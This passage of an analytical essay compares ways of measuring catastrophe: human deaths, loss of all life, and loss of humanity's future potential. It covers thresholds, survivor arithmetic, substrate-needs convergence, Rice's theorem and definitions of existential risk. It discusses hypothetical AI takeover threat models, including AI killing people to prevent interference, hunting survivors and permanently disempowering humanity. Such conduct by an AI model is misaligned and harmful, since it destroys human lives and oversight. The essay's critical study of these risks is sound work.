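The opposite error may matter more. If a disaster left a million people alive but permanently unable to have enough children to sustain the population, humanity would eventually die out. But the population could easily take until after 2100 to fall below 5,000, so the forecasting question would resolve as "no". Some participants in the 2022 tournament reasoned similarly about nuclear war. They thought that even if a war eventually doomed humanity, the resources left on Earth would keep 5,000 people alive until the deadline.

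### Prevention, response and resilience

Killing the last 1% of humanity is much harder than its share of the deaths suggests. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains why using three layers of defence.

Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. People tend to avoid and discourage whatever harms them, so most dangerous processes never get far. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, for example by containing an outbreak while it is still in one region. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. People live all over the planet, and some are cut off from outside contact for months or have several years' food. A few survivors might be able to rebuild.

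To cause extinction, a threat has to get through all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction.

With invented figures of 10% for c, 20% for g and 1% for e, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2% and the chance of extinction is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Much of the disagreement over thresholds is about whether to include e. Two people could agree on everything that happens up to the deaths of several billion people and still give answers that differ by a factor of 100, because one is asked about catastrophe and the other about extinction.

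The choice of measure also affects where to spend money. Halving any of the three factors halves the chance of extinction, so shelters that cut e from 1% to 0.5% would reduce that chance as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe. But the shelters would leave the 2% chance of a global catastrophe unchanged. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large enough budget across all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

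AI may be unusual at the third layer. A gamma-ray burst could reach everyone by striking the whole planet, and a virus could do so by travelling with its hosts before anyone noticed. In the AI scenario that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe, a system improves unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system can anticipate where people will hide. If e were 50% instead of 1% in the example above, the chance of extinction would rise from 0.02% to 1%, while the chance of a global catastrophe would stay at 2%.

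An AI system could also cause human extinction without hunting people down. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that is indifferent to human survival and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. Bunkers would protect people for a while, but the environment outside would no longer be able to support them.

Research on where people could survive a catastrophe mostly concerns dangers other than AI. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, covers nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics. It finds no place that would withstand all of them. Australia does best, but it would still need continued trade and cooperation with other countries. These findings apply to a pandemic designed with AI's help. They are probably of little use for judging whether people could survive a hostile AI system, which could reach Australia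 too.

### Eight million survivors

Suppose that an engineered pandemic and the chaos after it kill 99.9% of humanity. Eight million people are left. Rodriguez uses this number for a rough calculation. If the survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, extinction happens only if all 800 fail. Provided that the groups' fates are independent, the probability is

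0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. The result depends heavily on the size of the groups. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance of failure for each, the probability of extinction is 45%. With eight groups of a million it is 92%. Rodriguez doesn't find these higher figures plausible, because it is hard to see why a community of 100,000 people, let alone a million, would be almost certain to vanish completely.

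She expects that survivors would first live on what was left in shops and warehouses. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity but left buildings and roads intact, she thinks these stocks would last the smaller population between a year and a decade. In that time people could learn subsistence farming, which already supports between one and two billion people. Even with 99.99% dead, extensive damage and a temporary nuclear winter, she considers extinction within about a generation "fairly unlikely", though she is less sure of this case.

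The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. This is tolerable for natural shocks, since a drought in one region does not affect a fishing village on another continent. The assumption fails for an enemy that is looking for survivors. If there is a 5% chance that such an enemy finds every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a pandemic would cause human extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a hostile AI system would.

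Humanity could also survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. In Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* (2021), 25 forecasters put the chance at 69%, assuming that the population falls below 400 million by 2100 and extinction doesn't follow within twenty years. Beckstead thinks full recovery from a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions is more likely than not, but he is wary of being confident about it. Historians don't agree on what caused the scientific and industrial progress of the last few centuries, so nobody knows which losses would stop it from resuming.

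A weakened civilization would also be less able to handle the next disaster. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have alone. Still, ÓhÉigeartaigh judges in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction "remains a very high bar", even for several such threats combined.

### The complaint about shifting definitions

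Because the bar is so high, people who are sceptical that AI will cause extinction often feel that their opponents change the subject. Guillaume Lajoie, an AI researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, described this in 2023, after he and three colleagues published an essay against making existential risk from AI a global priority. He said that when he explains why extinction doesn't greatly worry him, the other person typically brings up harms that are very bad but not existential, and implies that he is denying those too. He in fact accepts that AI could do grave damage to society.

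His co-author Dhanya Sridhar complained of a similar switch in who is said to cause the harm. In her account, the conversation starts with an AI system that pursues its own goals, but when she questions that, it shifts to a human organisation with a powerful AI tool.

The complaint is fair when the conclusion depended on the original claim. Suppose someone argues that governments should put AI ahead of most other problems because it could kill everyone, and then, when challenged, defends only the claim that it will spread disinformation. Disinformation may be a serious problem, but it doesn't justify the same priority. If the fallback is a pandemic that kills two billion people, the argument for urgency is almost as strong as before, even if the sceptic was right to object to the word "extinction".

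Lajoie, Sridhar and their colleague Blake Richards prefer the term "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk". It addresses Sridhar's complaint well, since it specifies that the AI system is the one acting. It doesn't address Lajoie's, because a takeover could kill everyone, a few thousand people or nobody.

Another suggestion, from an online discussion among people worried about AI, is "omnicide", the killing of everyone. The word specifies how many die but not who kills them. It is also harder to water down than "existential threat", which people already use for dangers to an industry or a profession. Still, the person who suggested it admitted that someone could say "omnicide of artists" to mean unemployment. Neither term specifies both who does the killing and how many die, so a careful speaker would need to state both.

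### A billion deaths without extinction

A drawback of a strict extinction test is that it treats all outcomes short of extinction alike. If AI killed 7.9 billion people and the remaining 100 million eventually rebuilt, the answer to "Did AI cause human extinction?" would be no. The answer would also be no if AI killed a billion people, or if it spent a century curing cancer and harming nobody.

Some of the people most worried about an AI takeover doubt that it would kill everyone. They dislike arguing about the last survivors, and at least one has wished for a short term that covers both a billion deaths and humanity's loss of control over its future. Extinction was never their whole claim, so they aren't retreating when they bring up outcomes short of it, but they would be easier to believe if they made this clear at the start.

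In place of that vocabulary, Beckstead called the deaths of hundreds of millions of people a "level 1" event and extinction a "level 2" event, and argued for working on both. He thought level 1 events were far more likely than level 2 events for almost every hazard he knew of, with advanced AI as the possible exception. Anyone who prepared only for extinction would therefore ignore most of the likely disasters.

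The forecasting institute's later project, which put extinction and a 50% fall in population into one group of bad outcomes, partly meets the objection, but readers can't tell from a single figure for the group how much of it is extinction, which is what Lajoie wants to pin down. Separate questions are better. The 2022 tournament had two, but they left a wide gap, from 800 million deaths to only 5,000 survivors. Adding questions about 50% and 90% of people dying would take forecasters little extra time and would let the two sides find out whether they disagree about the first billion deaths or only about the last few thousand people.

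## The loss of most or all life on Earth as the measure

A count of human deaths would be the same for a virus that killed every person and nothing else as for a process that also sterilised the oceans. The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen expect the second outcome from general AI, AI that can take on almost any task a human can.

Landry explained the view in a 2023 podcast interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*). He regards general AI as the final ecological hazard because he believes it would permanently destroy every ecosystem, with human extinction only part of the harm. But he thinks narrow AI, such as a medical adviser or a factory robot, can be very useful.

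Unlike any extinction in the fossil record, this loss would be permanent. According to a speech from the Australian Treasury (2026), there have been five or more mass extinctions in the past half-billion years, each of which removed a large share of species. After each one, the survivors spread and diversified, and within millions of years the planet was full of life again. Landry expects no such recovery from general AI.

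He also ranks extinction risks by number. The introduction to his list of biases that distort judgements of extinction risk refers to "category 1 and 2 extinction risks" but does not define them. In the interview he put general AI in the highest category of risk to the planet, which he described as a permanent end to all life. Category 1 therefore probably means the loss of all life. Category 2 may mean the loss of humanity alone, but that is a guess. In a later conversation, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry used the same numbers for causes. Category one there is an AI system that seizes power as a means to its goals, category two is people using AI to gain at the expense of others, and category three is the slow process behind his own forecast. The meaning of "category 1" in a quotation from Landry therefore depends on which list it comes from.

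### Why machinery might displace life

Landry and Ellen call that slow process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material in which a system runs, such as silicon and metal for a computer or cells for an animal. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, general AI would evolve towards expanding itself, until Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. The theory concerns only AI that has become self-sufficient, with machines running the mines, power stations and chip factories needed to make more machines.

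In Ellen's version of the argument, hardware breaks down, so an AI system that lasts must keep producing replacement parts. The parts and the code vary, and each variant affects its surroundings in many small ways that nobody designed. Some of these effects happen to help the variant survive or get copied. Over time, variants with these effects become more common, and the surroundings shift towards conditions that suit them.

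This can happen even if no component has a goal. The theory therefore differs from the more familiar idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI system with almost any goal would seek resources and power because they help achieve it. On Landry and Ellen's account, even a well-meaning system could drift if selection acted on its parts.

The drift would be dangerous because machines and organisms need different conditions. Ellen gives temperature as an example. Human bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions that work only near room temperature, while computer hardware is chemically inert in use and takes extreme heat to make. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, which includes a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, adds that machines and organisms also get energy in different ways and use different atoms.

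The remaining claim is that nobody could correct the drift. *The convergent dynamic we missed* states that control methods cannot constrain most of the machinery's effects on its environment, and that some of those effects feed back into more machinery. Landry expects the damage to show up over hundreds of years, and Ellen cites his estimate that ecosystem-wide extinction would take less than 500 years.

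*The convergent dynamic we missed* concludes that all humans would go extinct, which is much less than the extinction of all life. Some microbes grow at 122°C, and others live in rock kilometres below the surface. They might thrive in an environment that machines had altered enough to kill every mammal. The theory would predict the extinction of all life only if the machines pushed conditions beyond what any organism can survive, and the temperature example doesn't show that they would.

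### Selection against correction

A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that a harmful variant of some component reproduces faster than its rivals by a fraction s in each generation, and that inspection removes a fraction c of its copies. While the variant is rare, its share of the population changes by a factor of

(1 + s) × (1 − c)

per generation. With an advantage of 5% and an inspector that catches 10% of copies, the factor is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so the variant dies out. If the inspector catches none, the variant goes from one in a million to half the population in about 283 generations. At one generation a month, that takes 24 years.

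The danger from selection therefore depends on whether inspection misses any harmful variants. Landry and Ellen think it must miss some, and that it favours these by removing their detectable competitors. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in much the same way.

One critic replied that software is far easier to protect than bacteria because copies of an AI system could repeatedly check one another's entire code and shut down any that had changed. Ellen answered that such methods catch flipped bits but don't work for messier failures, such as a neural network's false outputs or unplanned interactions among automated factories. That is a fair point, but exact copying still removes one large source of variation, and the theory needs enough variation from other sources to replace it.

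Another critic noted that errors in chip factories don't accumulate until everyone is dead, because people and automated systems notice and fix them. Ellen's reply, probably the best part of the case, is that today's factories depend on living workers and an economy of living suppliers, so a factory that poisoned too many of them would have to stop. Self-sufficient machinery would not have that constraint, which would leave deliberate control as the only safeguard.

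Even so, an inspector who misses a harmful variant can still notice the harm. Oxygen levels are easy to measure, and the process is supposed to take centuries. Ellen anticipates this objection and says that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because life also depends on innumerable subtler conditions that no control system could track. But the health of living things is a fairly good indicator of those conditions. If frogs started dying everywhere, people would know that something was wrong long before they knew the cause. Whether they could then do anything about it depends on whether they could still switch the machines off, which is a different question from whether control is possible in principle.

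The claim about incompatible needs also has gaps. Human industry already runs furnaces at well over 1,000°C and keeps the heat inside them. A critic suggested that an AI system friendly to humans could put most of its machinery on other planets. Ellen objected that this assumes the AI is friendly, which is the point in dispute. That objection seems too quick, because the theory is supposed to apply even to systems that start out friendly. A critic can therefore fairly assume such a system and ask how it could stay friendly.

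*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true but recommends it for further attention. The point about factories seems to deserve that attention. The stronger claim, that safe general AI is impossible in principle, relies heavily on a theorem about computer programs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, is about properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

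No general method can perfectly detect harmful programs. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and releases a poison if P halts. The new program is harmful exactly when P halts, so a perfect detector of harmful programs could be used to determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, suggested that the theorem rules out only complete certainty. Landry disagreed, saying that in the general case one cannot establish that a system will be even 10% aligned with human interests for even ten minutes.

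Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works "in the general case", meaning on all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A program that prints one word and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. A cautious developer could also use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and run only the programs it calls "safe". The theorem allows such a checker, though it might often answer "don't know".

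General AI is still hard to verify. The seL4 proof covers several thousand lines of code that were designed to be proved correct, whereas a large neural network has billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a precise specification of "harmless to ecosystems for 500 years". These are practical difficulties and don't follow from the theorem, which applies equally to spreadsheets.

Rutt made a similar point with bridges. No engineer can guarantee that a bridge will survive every earthquake, but engineers can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry replied that engineers can do this because they have good models of stresses and forces, and that no equivalent models exist for AI. In his view, safety requires people to know a system's inputs, model how it works, predict its outputs, compare those outputs with a standard and prevent the bad ones. He thinks people can't do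 any of these well enough for AI.

Rutt then proposed sending a model a million test inputs and studying the statistics. Landry largely accepted this for a fixed range of inputs, but he pointed out that a model's outputs can become part of its later inputs, for example when people publish them and the next version trains on them. Past tests may then be a poor guide to future behaviour. This argument is better than the one from Rice's theorem and doesn't depend on it. It supports the conclusion that testing gives limited assurance about the distant future. However, Landry concludes that general AI is guaranteed to be incompatible with life, and being unable to prove a system safe does not prove that it is unsafe.

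In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen granted that Landry's answers on Rice's theorem need more explanation. One critic called the pair's nonstandard use of "proof" a strong negative signal, and complained that fully understanding Landry's reasoning would require reading a 517-page book of metaphysics that also gives "theorem" and "axiom" unusual meanings. Ellen replied that he and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead. He added that formal proofs need not use mathematical notation, as software verification shows, and that an argument nobody in the field had found in twenty years was bound to look unfamiliar.

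The change of wording was sensible, but the comparison with software verification weakens Ellen's case. People trust those proofs because a computer, or a person who doesn't share the designer's outlook, can check each line. Landry and Ellen's argument is not yet in that form. Ellen has described work with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of whether general AI can be contained, which would at least give critics fixed premises to dispute.

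A reader can reject substrate-needs convergence and still accept the loss of life as a measure of catastrophe, because the severity of an outcome doesn't depend on how it comes about. A hostile AI system that removed oxygen from the air to stop its machines from rusting would do the same damage as substrate-needs convergence in much less time.

### What "most life" would measure

"All life" is clear, if extreme, because every way of counting gives 100%. "Most life" needs a unit, and the obvious ones disagree badly.

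Palaeontologists usually measure a mass extinction by the share of species lost. A 2011 paper by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, on whether a sixth mass extinction has begun, defined one as the loss of more than three-quarters of species within a geologically short time. The extinction 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact wiped out the large dinosaurs, roughly meets that benchmark.

Measuring loss by biomass, the total mass of living things, gives a very different result from counting species, because plants hold most of the biomass while most species are animals. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion, animals 2 billion and humans 0.06 billion. Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in 2011 that there are about 8.7 million species, excluding bacteria and similar microbes,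 and that 7.8 million of them are animals. The species total is very uncertain, but even a large error would not change the overall contrast.

| What dies | Species lost | Biomass lost | Likely effect on ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human | 1 in 8.7 million | 0.01% | most continue |
| Every animal | about 89% | 0.4% | many plants lose their pollinators |
| Every plant | about 3% at first | 82% | nearly all land animals starve |

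The death of every animal would easily pass the 75% benchmark for species loss but leave more than 99% of biomass in place. If every plant died, only a small share of species would be lost at first, although most of the others would soon die out too.

The number of living individuals is an even worse measure, because microbes are so numerous that losing all visible life would barely change the total. Earth has roughly 10^30 microbes and about 4 × 10^20 soil nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals. If all those nematodes died, the total would fall by less than one part in a billion.

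Published figures on wildlife can also mislead. Common Dreams' *Our Planet, Our Future* (2021) reports that the worldwide population of vertebrate wildlife fell by 68% between 1970 and 2016. The figure comes from the Living Planet Index, which averages the relative changes in monitored populations rather than counting animals. Suppose a group of 100 frogs shrinks to 10 while a flock of 10,000 birds stays the same. The index takes the geometric mean, √(0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.32, so it falls by 68% even though the total number of animals has fallen by less than 1%.

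The loss of working ecosystems comes closest to what Landry fears. Total biomass can rise even as ecosystems are lost. Bar-On and his colleagues estimate that human activity has cut the mass of wild mammals to about a sixth of its former level, while the mass of all mammals has roughly quadrupled because of livestock and people. Ecosystems are harder to count than species because nobody can say exactly where a forest stops being the same ecosystem. But the International Union for Conservation of Nature assesses whether ecosystems have collapsed, so a threshold is feasible. It would need to specify what share of ecosystems must collapse and how long they must go without recovering, and a species count would be a useful check on it.

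### Reasons to count other life

The choice of unit depends partly on why other life matters. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum argued in 2021 that nonhumans deserve moral consideration for their own sake, and that AI ethics gives them limited and inconsistent attention. They deliberately left open which nonhumans count and how to weigh them against people.

The measure depends on what one values about life. Someone who cares about the capacity to suffer or enjoy will count individual animals and ignore plants, except as food and shelter for those animals. Someone who values species as such will consider the loss of the last pair of rhinos worse than the deaths of a million chickens. Someone who values natural systems will count ecosystems.

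Concern for animals doesn't automatically make the loss of all life worse. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* raises the possibility that the extinction of all life on Earth would be positive on some views. For instance, if most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, a lifeless planet contains less misery than a living one. Few people would accept this conclusion, but anyone who counts only felt experience has to find out what wild animals experience before deciding whether their loss makes the catastrophe worse or less bad.

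### The chance that intelligence evolves again

There is also a reason to count other life that requires no concern for animals. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention humans. If humans die and other animals survive, another species might eventually develop intelligence and build a civilization. If everything dies, that second chance disappears. (Whether a successor would carry on what humans value is a further question.)

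Let r be the probability that another civilization arises, and v its value as a fraction of what humanity would have achieved. Set the loss from the end of all life at 1, assuming that life doesn't start again from nothing. The expected loss if only humans die is then

1 − r × v

With v equal to 1, the results are:

| Chance of another civilization | Loss if only humans die | How many times worse the loss of all life is |
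|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 10 |

The end of all life is much worse than human extinction only if another species would very likely replace humans. If the chance of replacement is 10%, the difference in badness is smaller than the error in any estimate of either. If it is 50%, preventing a threat to all life is worth as much as preventing a threat to humans alone that is twice as likely.

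Nobody knows r. Complex life may have around a billion years left before the brightening Sun makes Earth too hot, and humans appeared only 66 million years after the large dinosaurs died out. Yet the dinosaurs lived for 160 million years, according to the Australian Treasury speech, and as far as anyone can tell they never built anything. Intelligence evolved once, but this is weak evidence that it evolves easily, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved.

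The argument is weaker for AI than for other threats. A virus that killed every human would die out with its hosts and leave other animals alive. An AI system that had killed humans to prevent interference would presumably still exist millions of years later, and might also stop any other intelligent species that could interfere. If r, the chance that another civilization evolves, is 50% on an undisturbed planet and there is a 5% chance that the AI leaves Earth undisturbed, the chance of another civilization falls to 2.5%. By this reckoning, the loss of all life is only about 1.03 times as bad as human extinction. The chance of another civilization therefore matters for a pandemic that someone designs with AI's help, but hardly at all for a lasting AI takeover, even one that leaves other life intact.

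### A living planet without people

The usual objection to this approach is that it makes human extinction look minor. If a virus killed every human and harmed no other species, Earth would lose one species and a hundredth of a percent of its biomass, and by most ecological measures the planet would soon improve. A definition that counts this as a small catastrophe, or even as a benefit, is flawed.

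Landry can reply that ranking the loss of all life first doesn't make human extinction acceptable. He calls for removing all bias from judgments of both category 1 and category 2 risks, so he evidently doesn't regard either as minor.

A more complete answer is to add the losses. If the deaths of all humans count in full and the loss of other life counts on top, human extinction remains just as bad and the death of everything is worse. The objection applies only to measuring catastrophe by biomass or species alone, which treats humans as one mammal among thousands. Adding the losses does require a weight for other life relative to human life, and people will disagree about that weight when the two conflict. Anyone who gives other life some positive value can still agree that losing both is worse than losing one.

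*Not all extinctions are equal* argues that the total value of an extinction depends on features such as suffering, consent and reversibility. A planet without people could result from a massacre or from a gradual, voluntary decline in births, and the surviving wildlife would look much the same either way. This is a good reason to record how an extinction happened as well as what survived, though it doesn't determine how much the wildlife is worth.

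A measure that counts only human deaths has a problem too, because it leaves out the loss of other life. Suppose AI-run industry killed nearly everything outdoors while eight billion people lived comfortably in sealed cities, eating food from vats. Nobody would have died, so this would not count as a catastrophe by that measure. Most people would probably call it one anyway, and some of them would do so even if the residents were content.

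## The loss of humanity's future potential as the measure

If the machines outside never let the residents of those sealed cities leave, the residents' descendants will never do most of what a free civilization could have done over the next million years. Counts of deaths and lost species leave out this loss. Researchers who study existential risk include it by comparing the future humanity can still have after an event with the one it could have had before.

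### Four wordings of one idea

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes a hypothetical pandemic followed by full recovery, and "drastically" excludes permanent but minor losses, such as the extinction of one species of beetle.

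Ten years later Bostrom changed the wording to cover the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth, or anything that permanently and drastically destroys its "potential for desirable future development". "Premature" matters because every civilization will eventually run out of usable energy. Bostrom counts humanity's eventual extinction as a success if humanity has first achieved a reasonably large part of what it could.

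The word "desirable" fixes a different problem. In the plain sense of the word, a civilization's potential includes the ability to build a vast torture chamber as well as a paradise. Under the 2002 wording, permanently losing the ability to build the torture chamber might count as a loss. The later wording excludes that loss, but only by making the definition depend on a view of what is desirable.

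In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction no longer needs its own clause because it destroys potential anyway. The wording also leaves out "permanent" and "desirable", though Ord means both. For instance, the book does not count new dark ages as existential catastrophes, however terrible they would be. A later passage describes the loss as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which Ord sorts into a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form. The short definition is easy to remember, but anyone who reads only that sentence has to guess the qualifications.

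In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition that avoided the word "potential": "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. On Bostrom's wording, whether the takeover was a catastrophe seems to depend on whether humanity eventually escapes. That is strange, since people have the same reason to prevent the takeover either way. A definition based on expected value can classify the takeover as soon as it happens. If the future was worth 100 units, life under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of a full escape is 1%, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to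 1.

If humanity does escape, expected value rises again, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe". If the last chance of escape disappears instead, they count that as a second existential catastrophe. It removes all the remaining expected value, but that is only 1 unit, whereas the takeover removed 99. Judging severity with this definition therefore requires knowing the amount lost as well as the fraction.

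### Parfit's two gaps

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case for giving the future this much weight. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Most of Schubert's British participants answered as Parfit expected when asked about a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%.

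His reason was that civilization is only a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history took one day, the first 5,000 years would take less than half a second.

Bostrom calculates that if Earth supported a billion people for a billion years, and each lived for about a century, 10^16 people would live in that time. With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion. Killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million deaths and also prevent those 10^16 future lives, which is more than a million times the number of people killed in the 99% war.

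This comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild. Let q be the chance that they do, and V the value of the long future. Leaving aside the immediate deaths, the expected losses are

from peace to 99%: (1 − q) × V

from 99% to 100%: q × V

If q, the chance of recovery, is 99%, the second gap is 99 times the first. If q is 50%, the two are equal, and below that the first is larger. If q is close to the 69% chance of recovery given by Metaculus forecasters, the second gap is only a little over twice the first. Calling the second gap "very much greater" therefore requires more confidence in recovery than those forecasters had. The case for counting the lost future doesn't require that confidence, because V makes up nearly all of the loss in both gaps.

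### Delay, risk and "maxipok"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the argument beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom took an estimate that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and another that a human brain performs about 10^17. The number of simulated minds that could run at once is then

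10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated life lasts a century, 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster. That is about 3 × 10^28 per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. For readers who doubt that a simulation could have a life worth counting, he also gives a version with 10 billion biological humans around each star, in which more than 10 trillion potential lives are still lost per second.

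Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible, even though these figures seem to favor speed. An existential catastrophe would waste nearly all of the billions of years available, far more than a delay would. If the stars remained usable for just one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the paper's title for the loss from never expanding at all, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

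Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He introduced it in 2002 as a rule of thumb and said that there are other moral aims.

Maxipok does not account for differences in value among acceptable futures. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of an acceptable future worth 60 units, and another gives an 89% chance of one worth 100. Maxipok favors the first policy, even though its expected value is 54 and the second's is 89. The rule works well only if people today can do little to affect how good the acceptable futures are.

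The arithmetic also gives enormous weight to tiny changes in probability. With 10^16 lives at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems with very small chances and infinite values. Those problems affect how much people should do about a risk but not how severe the catastrophe would be, so someone can reject maxipok and keep the definition.

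### Greaves's four approaches

Greaves sorts the possible definitions into four approaches. The simplest uses extinction, which she limits to the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This approach leaves out permanent dictatorships and collapses that might be about as bad as extinction.

Another approach counts the value that an event actually destroys. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of that value. The drawback is that trivial acts can qualify. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. If one of those children founds a permanent world dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this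 a little strange but not obviously a problem, since nobody could have known what would follow.

The approach she prefers uses expected value. An event counts if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(immediate extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

"After" needs care, because bad news can lower expectations without doing any damage. In one of her examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent and keeps this secret. Years later people find out, and their estimate of the future collapses that day. The catastrophe was the takeover, and the discovery only revealed it. Greaves therefore calculates "after" from what an event would cause, leaving out what it would merely reveal. (The technical name for this calculation is counterfactual imaging.)

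Greaves's last approach defines catastrophe as the loss of potential, which she reads in three ways. Potential could mean the best future that is still possible. On this reading, a dictatorship that leaves a 1% chance of escape loses no potential, because the best future is still possible. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Dictatorship again loses no potential, because the dictator could always choose to resign. The third reading is expected value, which makes this approach the same as the previous one. Greaves concludes that it is less confusing to leave "potential" out of the official definition. That seems right for anyone doing calculations, though "potential" is much easier to explain to the public.

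### Four events in a future worth 100 units

Suppose that before each of four events, everyone expects a future worth 100 units, and nothing better is possible. Immediate extinction is worth 0.

- Die-off with recovery: a virus kills 90% of humanity. The survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding, for a future worth 98, and otherwise a future worth 2. In fact they rebuild.
- Permanent stagnation: a world government stops technological progress for good. Everyone is comfortable, and the future is worth 20.
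- Permanent disempowerment: AI systems take control without killing anyone and use nearly everything beyond Earth for worthless purposes. The future is worth 5. People at the time see a 2% chance of regaining control and the full 100 units, but they never do.
- Extinction: everyone dies and nothing of value follows.

The table gives the units lost under each approach and whether the event counts when α is 50%. The last column uses the first reading of potential, the best future still possible.

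| Event | Deaths | Extinction | Value lost in fact | Expected value lost | Potential lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-off with recovery | 7.2 billion | no | 2: no | 6.8: no | 2: no |
| Permanent stagnation | none | no | 80: yes | 80: yes | 80: yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | none | no | 95: yes | 93.1: yes | 0: no |
| Extinction | 8 billion | yes | 100: yes | 100: yes | 100: yes |

If α is 90%, stagnation no longer counts under any approach, but disempowerment still counts in the two value columns. The zero for disempowerment is due entirely to the 2% chance of regaining control, which shows why Greaves rejects this reading of potential.

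Whether the die-off counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on the survivors' chance of rebuilding. If that chance were only 40%, the expected loss would be 59.6 units, and the die-off would be an existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. This would be true even if the survivors did rebuild and the actual loss was 2 units.

The first two rows of the table are hard to accept, because a pandemic that kills 7.2 billion people doesn't count under this measure, while a comfortable stagnation that kills nobody does. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the deaths account for less than a ten-thousandth of a unit, so nearly all of the pandemic's 2 units represent lasting damage. People who find this absurd have a good reason to keep a separate measure for deaths, such as the thresholds for a global catastrophe. They may also doubt that future lives should count so heavily.

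### Whether stagnation and disempowerment count

For Bostrom, stagnation counts by definition. His 2012 paper lists four classes of existential risk:

- human extinction
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value
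- subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong

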